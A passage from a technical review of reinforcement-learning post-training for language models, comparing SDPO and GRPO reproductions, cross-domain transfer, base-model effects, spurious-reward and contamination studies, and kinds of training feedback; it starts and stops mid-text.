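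$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\ \Big\|\ \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here x is the problem and y_{<t} is the response up to position t. The negative gradient has the same form as a policy gradient in which each possible token's advantage is log(teacher's probability/student's probability).

Suppose a response to the earlier jar problem adds 240 and 168 but gets 418 instead of 408. At the middle digit, the student assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.3 to "0". The teacher, which is given a correct response, assigns them 0.1 and 0.8, so the advantage is −1.79 for "1" and +0.98 for "0". On the earlier line, where 24 × 10 is correctly 240, the teacher and student assign similar probabilities, so the advantage is close to zero. GRPO would penalise both lines equally. When every response in the group fails, SDPO can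 still use an error message for training, while GRPO has no training signal.

The code Hübotter and colleagues ran differs from the printed loss. For stability, the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, and some runs replace the KL divergence with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. To save memory, the code compares individual probabilities only for the student's most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

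### The original evaluation

For their main coding result, Hübotter and colleagues trained on 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6 with a random half of each problem's unit tests, then evaluated on the same problems with all the tests. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B's score had risen from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses.

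The paper discloses this setup and compares it to programming websites that show users some tests and hide others. The setup measures how well a method learns to solve a fixed set of problems from incomplete tests, but it can't show whether the model has improved on programming problems it has never seen.

Hübotter and colleagues held out test questions in their experiments on science questions and tool use, and they tuned both methods. They reported each method's best score within five hours of training. For Qwen3-8B, SDPO led by 6.4 points in chemistry, 2.9 in physics, 1.3 in materials science and 0.8 in tool use, but trailed by 3.1 in biology.

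### The same code with a split by problem

In October 2026, Adhinarta and colleagues published a reproduction built on SDPO's released code. They kept its prompts, feedback and coding hyperparameters but split the LiveCodeBench problems in half, one half for training and the other for testing. They also withheld half the unit tests for the training problems, as the original had. They trained three models with each method for 200 steps, using four seeds.

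The table's first three numeric columns show SDPO's lead over GRPO at step 80, roughly where the original comparison stopped. The last two show each method's change on unseen problems after 200 steps. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Training problems, tests used in training | Training problems, withheld tests | Unseen problems | SDPO's change, unseen problems | GRPO's change, unseen problems |
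|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.8 | +2.9 | −3.2 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.8 | +1.2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +13.2 | +12.3 | −7.5 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

At step 80, SDPO led on the training problems with all three models, so the reproduction recovered the early advantage. But SDPO trailed on unseen problems with all three.

Withholding unit tests had not revealed that SDPO was overfitting to the training problems. A problem's tests all check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them is usually correct and passes the rest. By step 200, SDPO had kept 76% to 91% of its gain on the training problems when the tests changed, so it had not overfitted to the tests.

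The original comparison also stopped at a point that favoured SDPO. On the training problems, GRPO learned more slowly but overtook SDPO after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. By step 200, GRPO led on the withheld tests by 46.2% to 44.0% with the 8B model and by 49.2% to 45.4% with the 14B model. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems throughout.

The original scores measured success only on familiar problems, though nothing here suggests they were wrong. The method's weakness is that training on one set of problems did not help with others, whereas GRPO improved on unseen problems after training on the same set.

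Each half contains only about 65 problems, so a change of 3.7 points is between two and three problems. The spread across seeds doesn't include the variation from which problems landed in the test half. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would measure that variation. Still, GRPO finished 13.1 points ahead on unseen problems with Olmo, a gap of eight or nine problems, and the ranking was the same with all three models.

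The coding settings were also chosen using an evaluation that rewarded success on familiar problems. With 32 problems per step, 200 steps go through the training half about 100 times. A sweep validated on unseen problems might have led to gentler settings for SDPO. Stopping at step 80 would not have been enough, because SDPO's score on unseen problems at that step was within 0.5 points of where it started with both Qwen models and well below it with Olmo.

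### Five domains

Adhinarta and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B separately on five domains. Four were kinds of multiple-choice science question, and the fifth was tool use, in which the model turns a request into a software call. They tested every trained model on all five, with four seeds and 16 responses per question (avg@16). Their table therefore covers both kinds of transfer, retraining the recipe in each domain and testing each trained model in the other four.

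| Trained on | Base model, same domain | SDPO, same domain | GRPO, same domain | SDPO, average change in the other four | GRPO, average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
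| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

When the methods were tested in the domain they were trained on, SDPO clearly led only in chemistry, and GRPO clearly led in tool use. In the other three domains, the methods were within a standard deviation of each other. The original paper also found SDPO's largest lead in chemistry, so that result has held up best.

Every science-trained SDPO model got worse on average outside its training domain. After biology training, the materials science score fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After physics training, the tool-use score averaged 12.5% with a standard deviation of 16.6 points, so some seeds lost far more than others. These scores can't show whether a model lost knowledge or only the right output format, because a model that answers a tool request as if it were a multiple-choice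 question would score close to zero even with its knowledge intact. Reading the rollouts would show which happened.

Tool use is the exception. After SDPO training on it, the model improved slightly elsewhere but finished 4.4 points below the base model on tool use itself. The original paper reported 68.5% for SDPO on tool use. Different reporting rules may partly explain the discrepancy, because Hübotter and colleagues took the best score within five hours and Adhinarta and colleagues took the score at step 200. In the reproduction, SDPO's tool-use accuracy tended to peak early and then decline.

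Learning rate is a serious confound in the five-domain comparison. SDPO was trained at 10⁻⁵ and GRPO at 10⁻⁶, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. This tenfold difference alone could explain much of the forgetting. In the fine-tuning sweep by Cho and colleagues, the same increase in learning rate made a model lose most of its earlier correct answers.

The original paper's test of forgetting also suggests that the learning rate matters. After the coding runs, Hübotter and colleagues measured instruction following, writing and general knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5% before training to 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. SDPO's coding hyperparameters, which the reproduction copied, include the lower learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The training data and test tasks were different too, so this is only a hint. A direct test would train SDPO on the science questions at several learning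 rates and compare its drop in scores on other tasks with GRPO's when both reach the same accuracy in the training domain.

The learning rate can't explain the coding result in the same way, since SDPO failed to improve on unseen problems even at 10⁻⁶.

### Lost expressions of doubt and narrow training data

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the PACED-RL team) propose an explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to hesitate or check its work, so a student that copies it learns to sound confident without having the information that justified the confidence. On an unfamiliar problem, the student then sticks with a wrong approach. They built on SDPO's code and released their own code and training logs.

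In a first experiment, a 7B reasoning model attempted 100 hard mathematics problems with and without the solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 uses of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With it, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses.

Next, they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided responses and to 20.2% with the solution-guided ones. Training on correct answers can therefore hurt performance. But the guided responses were also about six times shorter, so this experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from expressing less doubt or from leaving out working.

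Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by changing GRPO so that it always penalised the ten words, even in correct responses. The model wrote shorter responses and scored lower, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO. This is better evidence, but penalising ten common words might hurt any model. A control run that penalised equally frequent neutral words would strengthen the causal claim.

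The second part of the explanation is task coverage, the number and variety of problems in the training data. Kim and colleagues point out that the original's 2,400 chemistry questions come from six templates, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight. A held-out chemistry question is therefore still of a type seen in training. The coding evaluation reused the same 131 problems. In their own mathematics runs, by contrast, Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 distinct problems and tested on separate competitions.

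To test the effect of coverage directly, they trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and with GRPO on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO's scores improved as the number of training problems grew. SDPO lowered the model's scores most when trained on the fewest problems, and the scores were still below their starting level after training on the full dataset.

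The coverage results fit the reproduction well. Trained on about 65 coding problems, SDPO learned those problems quickly but did not improve on others. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same problems and did improve on others. In mathematics, more data also reduced the harm from SDPO without producing a gain. SDPO might do better with several thousand coding problems, because in coding, error messages give the teacher information other than a finished solution.

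The evidence about the loss of expressed doubt is harder to apply to the five domains because Adhinarta and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, so its responses presumably expressed little doubt to begin with. Large losses in that mode suggest another cause, and the learning rate is an obvious candidate.

### Transfer after reward-based training

Other studies report more favourable results for reinforcement learning from rewards, but most compare a trained model with its base model rather than with a rival method.

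Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open-weight models that did well in mathematics. They tested the models on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on conversation and instruction following. Gains carried over to these areas in some models but not in others. Released models differ in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so the survey alone can't identify the cause. The study also made a fairer comparison by training models on the same mathematics problems with each method, and found that reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning.

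In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 training examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and released the data, models and code. They found that the effects of reinforcement learning depended strongly on the domain. They conclude that in mathematics, code and science it can draw out what a model learned in pretraining, and that it is more likely to build new reasoning skills in domains that pretraining covered poorly. Their two models beat leading open reinforcement-learning models by 7.3% and 7.8% on 17 tasks. Because both were trained on all six domains, which include every domain in the test suite, this shows the benefit of broad training data more than transfer between domains.

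*ROSS* (2026), a study of how to reuse old rollouts that links to a code repository, includes a cleaner comparison. It trained one copy of a 35B model on mathematics and another on code. The average coding score rose from 39.7% to 41.2% after training on mathematics and to 42.1% after training on code. The average mathematics score rose from 72.8% to 74.2% after training on code and to 75.2% after training on mathematics. Training on the other domain thus gave about 60% of the gain from training on the tested domain. The gains are only 1 to 2.5 points, though, so seed noise could change that share considerably.

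#### Agentic coding

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report the largest gains, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, on 1,000 changes to software repositories and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if a repository change broke something that had worked before.

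| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Few; same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Different agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (revision of 3) | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects of many hours, different agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% |

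Mehta and colleagues fixed the final checkpoint in advance and tuned no settings on these benchmarks, so selection bias is not a concern. The pooled improvement is statistically significant, including on the benchmarks released after they collected the training data.

Some individual gains are imprecise. On SWE-Marathon, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five out of 20. On DeepSWE, the table uses a public score for the untrained model, which scored only 26.5% in the team's own run. The Terminal-Bench 3 result leaves out eight runs that failed for technical reasons, and counting them as failures would lower the score from 12.1% to 10.8%.

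Mehta and colleagues also compared the two models' work on tasks that only the trained model solved. The untrained model typically built most of a feature but missed a requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. The trained model checked the whole specification. They conclude that the model learned how to finish work more than it gained new knowledge. This is plausible, but they chose the examples from the trained model's successes, which would tend to make its habits look good.

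The study includes only one training run and no comparison with another method, so it doesn't establish a lead in the sense defined above. GRPO, or fine-tuning on successful attempts, might have produced gains as large on the same tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the tasks, and the paper's main text links to neither the tasks nor the training code.

#### Games

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to more distant tasks. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems, all with the same recipe. They then gave all the models three attempts at each of 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of short reasoning tasks.

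| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The games model scored 1.19 points higher than the mathematics model, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for the choice of puzzles but not for variation between training runs. Training on mathematics gave most of the gain that training on games did, so the evidence that training outside the test domain can help is much stronger than the evidence that games work best.

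Creus Castanyer and colleagues kept the same settings for all three domains, and those settings may have suited games best. They developed their system for games, and their experiments with the game Snake showed that results depended heavily on the learning rate. The three training sets also differed in coverage, since a game can generate a new starting position for each episode, while a mathematics problem stays the same. Reasoning Gym also includes a games category. The changes on mathematics competitions and software bugs after games training were inconclusive. The researchers trained with the public library Prime-RL, but the paper's main text contains no link to their own code.

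### What separates the cases

Models that learned from rewards on their own attempts mostly kept or improved their scores outside their training, while models that learned to match a better-informed copy of themselves often scored lower. The studies also differed in many other ways, which the table shows.

| Study | Training signal | Distinct training tasks | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
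| Adhinarta and colleagues, coding | Teacher or reward | About 65 | New problems from the same source | SDPO and GRPO |
| Adhinarta and colleagues, five domains | Teacher or reward | About 2,000 in chemistry | Other subjects | SDPO and GRPO, at different learning rates |
| Kim and colleagues | Teacher or reward | 1 to about 14,000 | Mathematics competitions | SDPO and GRPO |
| Mehta and colleagues | Reward | 1,700 | New kinds of coding task | Before and after |
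| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Reward | 100 | Reasoning puzzles | Games, mathematics and code |

Only the comparisons of SDPO with GRPO vary the training signal on the same data. They support the view that the signal matters, most convincingly for unseen coding problems. The successes with agentic coding and games add little support, because nobody trained SDPO on those tasks. The models also range from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters, and Mehta and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited forgetting.

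Separating these causes would take a factorial experiment. A team could train SDPO and GRPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 coding problems, sweep the learning rate for each method at each size, and choose the settings on held-out coding problems. It would then test the best configuration from each sweep on unseen coding problems and on a fixed set of science, mathematics and tool-use questions. If SDPO's losses disappeared at a lower learning rate, tuning would mainly explain the five-domain result. If they shrank only as the number of problems grew, task coverage would be the better explanation.

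With five learning rates, this design needs 30 runs, not counting repeats with new seeds. A team can first score each checkpoint it already has on a few hundred questions from other domains, which takes less compute. The scores show when the losses begin and whether they begin before the method has made most of its gain in the training domain.

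## Whether gains carry over to other base models

A team reproducing a method often has to use a different base model, because the original is outdated, too large or not public. The method can then fail even if the code is correct and the training problems are the same. Base models differ in which responses they can generate for GRPO to reward, which benchmark problems they have already seen, which prompts they can follow and how much room earlier post-training has left for improvement.

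### What the base model has to supply

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose responses all score the same, so a problem that the model never solves or always solves teaches it nothing. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem with probability p produces both right and wrong responses with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of eight that give a signal |
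|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 3.5% | 24.8% |
| 20% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 33.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

Base models with the same average accuracy can get very different amounts of training signal. At 50% accuracy, a model that solves every problem half the time gets a signal from almost every group of sampled answers, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gets none.

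In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. They released their code.

| Model | Produces the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
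| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on the quotation | 42.8% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest and one of the newest of these models, but it learned nothing until fine-tuning made the quotation likely enough to sample. But there is no universal threshold. On one AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quotation, and reached only 10.2%.

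A capable model can also score poorly because of the prompt. Hou's one-billion-parameter model, for instance, almost never answered correctly without worked examples. Other models may have little left to gain after earlier post-training. Gan and colleagues' web agent hardly improved until they chose tasks that left it more room to improve.

### Gains from rewards with no information

*Spurious Rewards* is the best-known demonstration that a result can depend on the model family. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards, and released their code. They measured the gains on MATH-500, where the model's reported starting score was 49.4%.

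| Reward | Responses that score 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Those that match the most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything inside an answer box | 13.8 |

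Even if this starting score is too low, as Chandak and colleagues argue, that can't explain why the other model families behaved so differently. Scores for the Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell with the wrong and random rewards, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct ones. Even within the Qwen family, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one.

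Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits from pretraining, and their main example is "code reasoning". Before RL training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, which the model could not run. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. The paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. After training with any of the weak or meaningless rewards, about 90% or more of the responses contained code.

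Making every response begin with a promise to use Python raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% without training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and that a response must at least produce a readable answer to earn the reward.

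#### How random rewards can move a model

Random rewards give an average advantage of zero, so they should not push the model in any particular direction. But when a token's probability is outside the clipping range, clipping blocks only the updates that would move it further out, so the average update pushes it back towards the range.

If the clip range is 0.2, a token sampled with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can cross either one. A token sampled with probability 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, but its probability can't cross the upper limit because it can't exceed 1. The update can therefore raise this token's probability after it falls below 0.68, but no increase can trigger a push back down. Over many steps, the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens it already usually produced.

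When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, either in the code or by making only one update per batch, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 steps. Some unclipped runs still reached high scores by chance. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether random rewards help because they used different batch settings or seeds.

### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the central result that random and wrong rewards improve the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not those of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They attribute Qwen's gains mainly to contamination, meaning that benchmark problems were in the model's training data. They released their code.

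Their test gives a model the first 60% of a problem's text and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had already seen many of the problems. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3, the family used in many of the studies discussed so far. There is almost no sign that Minerva was memorised, even though it dates from 2022, so a benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to whether models have memorised it.

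They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Because the exact answers had many decimals, they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with partial credit for close answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or wrong rewards, it stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. Those gains faded when the problems had ten steps instead of five. Rewarding inaccurate answers made its performance collapse.

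Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorised answers. Their experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematics in general, but it doesn't isolate memory as the cause. Long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. A habit such as writing code might help with only one of the two, and then the code-reasoning explanation would predict the same result. A more direct test would compare the gain on MATH-500 problems the model could complete from memory with the gain on those it could not.

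Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the scores of its pretrained-only models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement during training therefore only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template.

### The dispute in 2026

Shao and colleagues' results contain evidence both for and against contamination. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data, the gains from every reward except the correct one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, although each test has only 30 problems. But the model kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems changed, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. It did stop using code when the problems were reworded with a different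 story, so it may have memorised types of problem along with their methods.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which also comes with code, looks for memorisation inside the model. It claims that certain layers switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A better answer format or more use of code could produce the same change, so this selection partly assumes that the gains come from memorisation.

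*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They believe their training data were new to Qwen2.5-Math because none of the datasets appear among its listed sources. But the model could still have been trained on copies of the same problems from elsewhere on the web. Wu and colleagues' objection also concerns the test problems more than the training problems.

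Clay and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two mathematics benchmarks when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied chat prompts they barely improved one score and lowered the other. An instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, though it largely kept its general knowledge.

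Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help when the prompts are narrow and the model already favours correct answers. The OLMo result fits this poorly, because a model that solves 86% of GSM8K problems seems to favour correct answers already. Its training prompts may have been harder than GSM8K, but in that case a team could not predict the effect of random rewards from the GSM8K score.

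The explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Clipping can explain why random rewards strengthen behaviour that is already likely, and Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism in their account. Whether the score then rises depends on the behaviour, which could be a better format, a useful method or a memorised answer. All three probably contributed on MATH-500, but no study has convincingly measured how much each did. The two sides have also moved closer. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* states that random-reward gains on Qwen need not reflect real improvements in capability, and the conference version recommends testing several model families and including meaningless rewards as controls.

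### Techniques that depend on size or earlier post-training

A change to GRPO that genuinely improves results on one model can worsen them on another. *Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared common techniques on the pretrained-only and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. All the experiments used the open-source library ROLL, public training data and six mathematics benchmarks.

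| Technique | Pretrained-only models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Little effect on variety, sometimes lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens instead of within each response (8B only) | Better | Usually worse |

Token averaging and a wider clipping limit are both part of DAPO. A team trying to reproduce DAPO's gains on a post-trained model could therefore find that token averaging hurts performance, even with correct code. *Tricks or Traps?* suggests that the pretrained-only models changed so little between updates that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens, so widening the limit could have little effect.

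The post-trained models also had less room to improve. They started with much higher scores, and further training added only about 2%. A technique that adds several points to a pretrained-only model could be impossible to detect on them.

The best setting also varied with model size. Among the post-trained models, the 8B version did best with an upper limit of 0.28 and the 4B version with 0.32. *Tricks or Traps?* describes a possible "scaling law" for small models, but 0.32 was the highest value tested, and two sizes are too few to establish a law. The study also covers only one model family, and the shaded bands on its curves show fluctuations during training, not differences between seeds. Its results support the need to retune settings more strongly than they support these particular values.

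### Self-distillation needs a capable teacher

SDPO uses the model as its own teacher, so its gains depend on how well the base model can use feedback. When Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on several sizes of Qwen3, SDPO's lead was small on the smallest models and grew with size. With the older Qwen2.5-Instruct models, SDPO beat GRPO at 7B but fell behind at 1.5B. Mixing the two methods' advantage estimates worked much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly worse on larger models.

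These scores come from the coding evaluation that reused the training problems. The trend may therefore show that larger models learn familiar problems faster with SDPO, not that they generalise better.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy on held-out questions in four sciences. Its method, VPD, also trains the teacher to better distinguish good responses from bad ones when given the feedback. The main text has no link to code.

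| Post-trained model | Before training | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

SDPO again did worse than GRPO on the smallest model and slightly better on the two larger ones. VPD did best on all three. But on Qwen3-4B-Base, which has only been pretrained, both SDPO and VPD finished below GRPO. SDPO's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and VPD's collapsed later in training.

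Model size can't explain that collapse, because SDPO worked on the smaller, post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that a pretrained-only model can't follow instructions well enough to use the feedback, so the teacher's predictions mislead the student. This is plausible, but they tested only one pretrained-only model. SDPO also collapsed in mathematics on the post-trained Qwen3-8B, so instruction tuning isn't enough to prevent collapse.

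A team can test part of this explanation before training by showing the base model its failed attempts with the feedback and measuring whether its second answers are correct more often than those written without feedback. If they aren't, the model is unlikely to be a useful teacher.

### A minimum test across models

If a method is tested on a Qwen model that has only been pretrained and a Llama model that is instruction-tuned, a difference in gains could come from the model family or from the instruction tuning. A team can start to separate these explanations with three models: the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of one model, and a model from another family that matches one of them in size and training stage. OLMo is a useful second family because its training data are public, so a team can search them for the test problems.

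The test could then run as follows:

1. Try several prompt formats on each untrained model, including one without a chat template, and keep the best for that model. Choose on validation problems.
2. Sample eight responses to each training problem and count the groups with both right and wrong answers. If there are very few, use easier problems for every method on that model.
3. Run a new sweep for the new method and for GRPO on each model, with equal budgets.
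4. Retrain the chosen configurations with fresh seeds.
5. Train each model with random rewards, using the new method's chosen settings and the same number of steps.
6. Test on problems written after the training data of all three models, or on newly generated ones, as well as on the original benchmark.

With five learning rates per method and three seeds for each final configuration, this takes 30 sweep runs, 18 final runs and 9 random-reward runs. A team with less compute can use smaller models, but it should limit its claims to models of that size.

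The team can create the random-reward control by shuffling the real rewards within each group. This keeps the number of successes in each group the same but breaks the link between a response and its score. The control needs several seeds and enough training steps, since random rewards took more than 100 steps to help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For a self-distillation method, the control should also pair responses with the wrong feedback, because correctly matched feedback would still contain useful information.

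If the new method gains 12 points and the random control gains 10, the benchmark score can rise by 10 points without any information about which answers are right. The real reward may still have contributed more than 2 points, because a model trained with correct rewards may improve in a different way. In *Spurious Rewards*, code use first rose with correct rewards and later fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Results on new problems better measure how much the real reward helped.

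Sets of newly written problems are usually small, so they have the same limits as other small benchmarks. Generated problems avoid this but may test a narrower skill. The completion test can check either kind with only one response per problem. A high completion rate is strong evidence of contamination, but a low one doesn't rule it out, because the model may have seen a translated or reworded version.

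### When only one family improves

The first check is whether the gains differ between model families. If the gain is 8 points on Qwen with a standard error of 2, and 2 points on Llama with a standard error of 3, only the Qwen gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the gains is 6 points with a standard error of 3.6, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13. Because that interval includes zero, these results don't establish that the method works better on Qwen.

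If the difference is clear, the other measurements help to explain it.

| Observation | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Almost no groups in the second family have mixed rewards | The method had little to learn from, so its failure there is uninformative |
| Neither the new method nor GRPO improves the second family | The data, prompt or remaining room for improvement is the likely problem |
| GRPO improves the second family but the new method does not | The method depends on something that the first family provides |
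| Random rewards give a similar gain in the first family | The benchmark gain is not evidence that the reward taught the model anything |
| The first family's gain disappears on new problems | The model may have recalled answers or learned something specific to the benchmark |

If the method beats a tuned GRPO on new problems in Qwen, and the random control does not improve, the gain is real for that model. If the method then fails in Llama, the gain in Qwen still stands, but the paper's title and abstract should name the Qwen family. The team should extend the claim to language models in general only after the method also beats tuned GRPO in a second family.

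## Whether gains carry over to other kinds of feedback

A team that applies a method to a new task often has to change the source of feedback. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't grade a short story, so a team training on stories needs a reward model, a written critique or a human judge. These sources supply different information and fail in different ways.

| Feedback channel | What training receives | Typical weakness |
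|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward | A number for each response, usually 0 or 1 | No information about what went wrong |
| Learned reward model | A number predicted from earlier judgements | Can overrate a response that only looks good |
| Written critique | Text about mistakes and how to fix them | Depends on the critic's ability and what it was shown |
| Execution output | Error messages, test results and run times | May report a symptom far from its cause |
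| Human judgement | A choice, a score or a comment | Slow, costly and limited by the judge's time and information |

Replacing a verifier with a reward model leaves the loss formula unchanged but can still change training a lot. Suppose a reward model gives four responses 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the first and last get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. If a verifier passed two of the four, the passing responses would get +1 and the failing ones −1. A score difference that may be noise in the reward model therefore has more influence here than the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

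Text feedback requires a larger change to the method, because a sentence doesn't provide a numerical advantage for training. The model can read the feedback and try again, or act as its own teacher while reading it, as in SDPO. It can also learn to predict the feedback.

### Reinforcement learning from critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, assume that critiques are available during training but not when people use the model. They train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. Ordinary GRPO can train on both attempts, but it may mainly teach the model to revise well. To improve the first attempt, they add one of two objectives.

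The first method, RLTF-SD, trains the model to give its second answer straight away. Its update is

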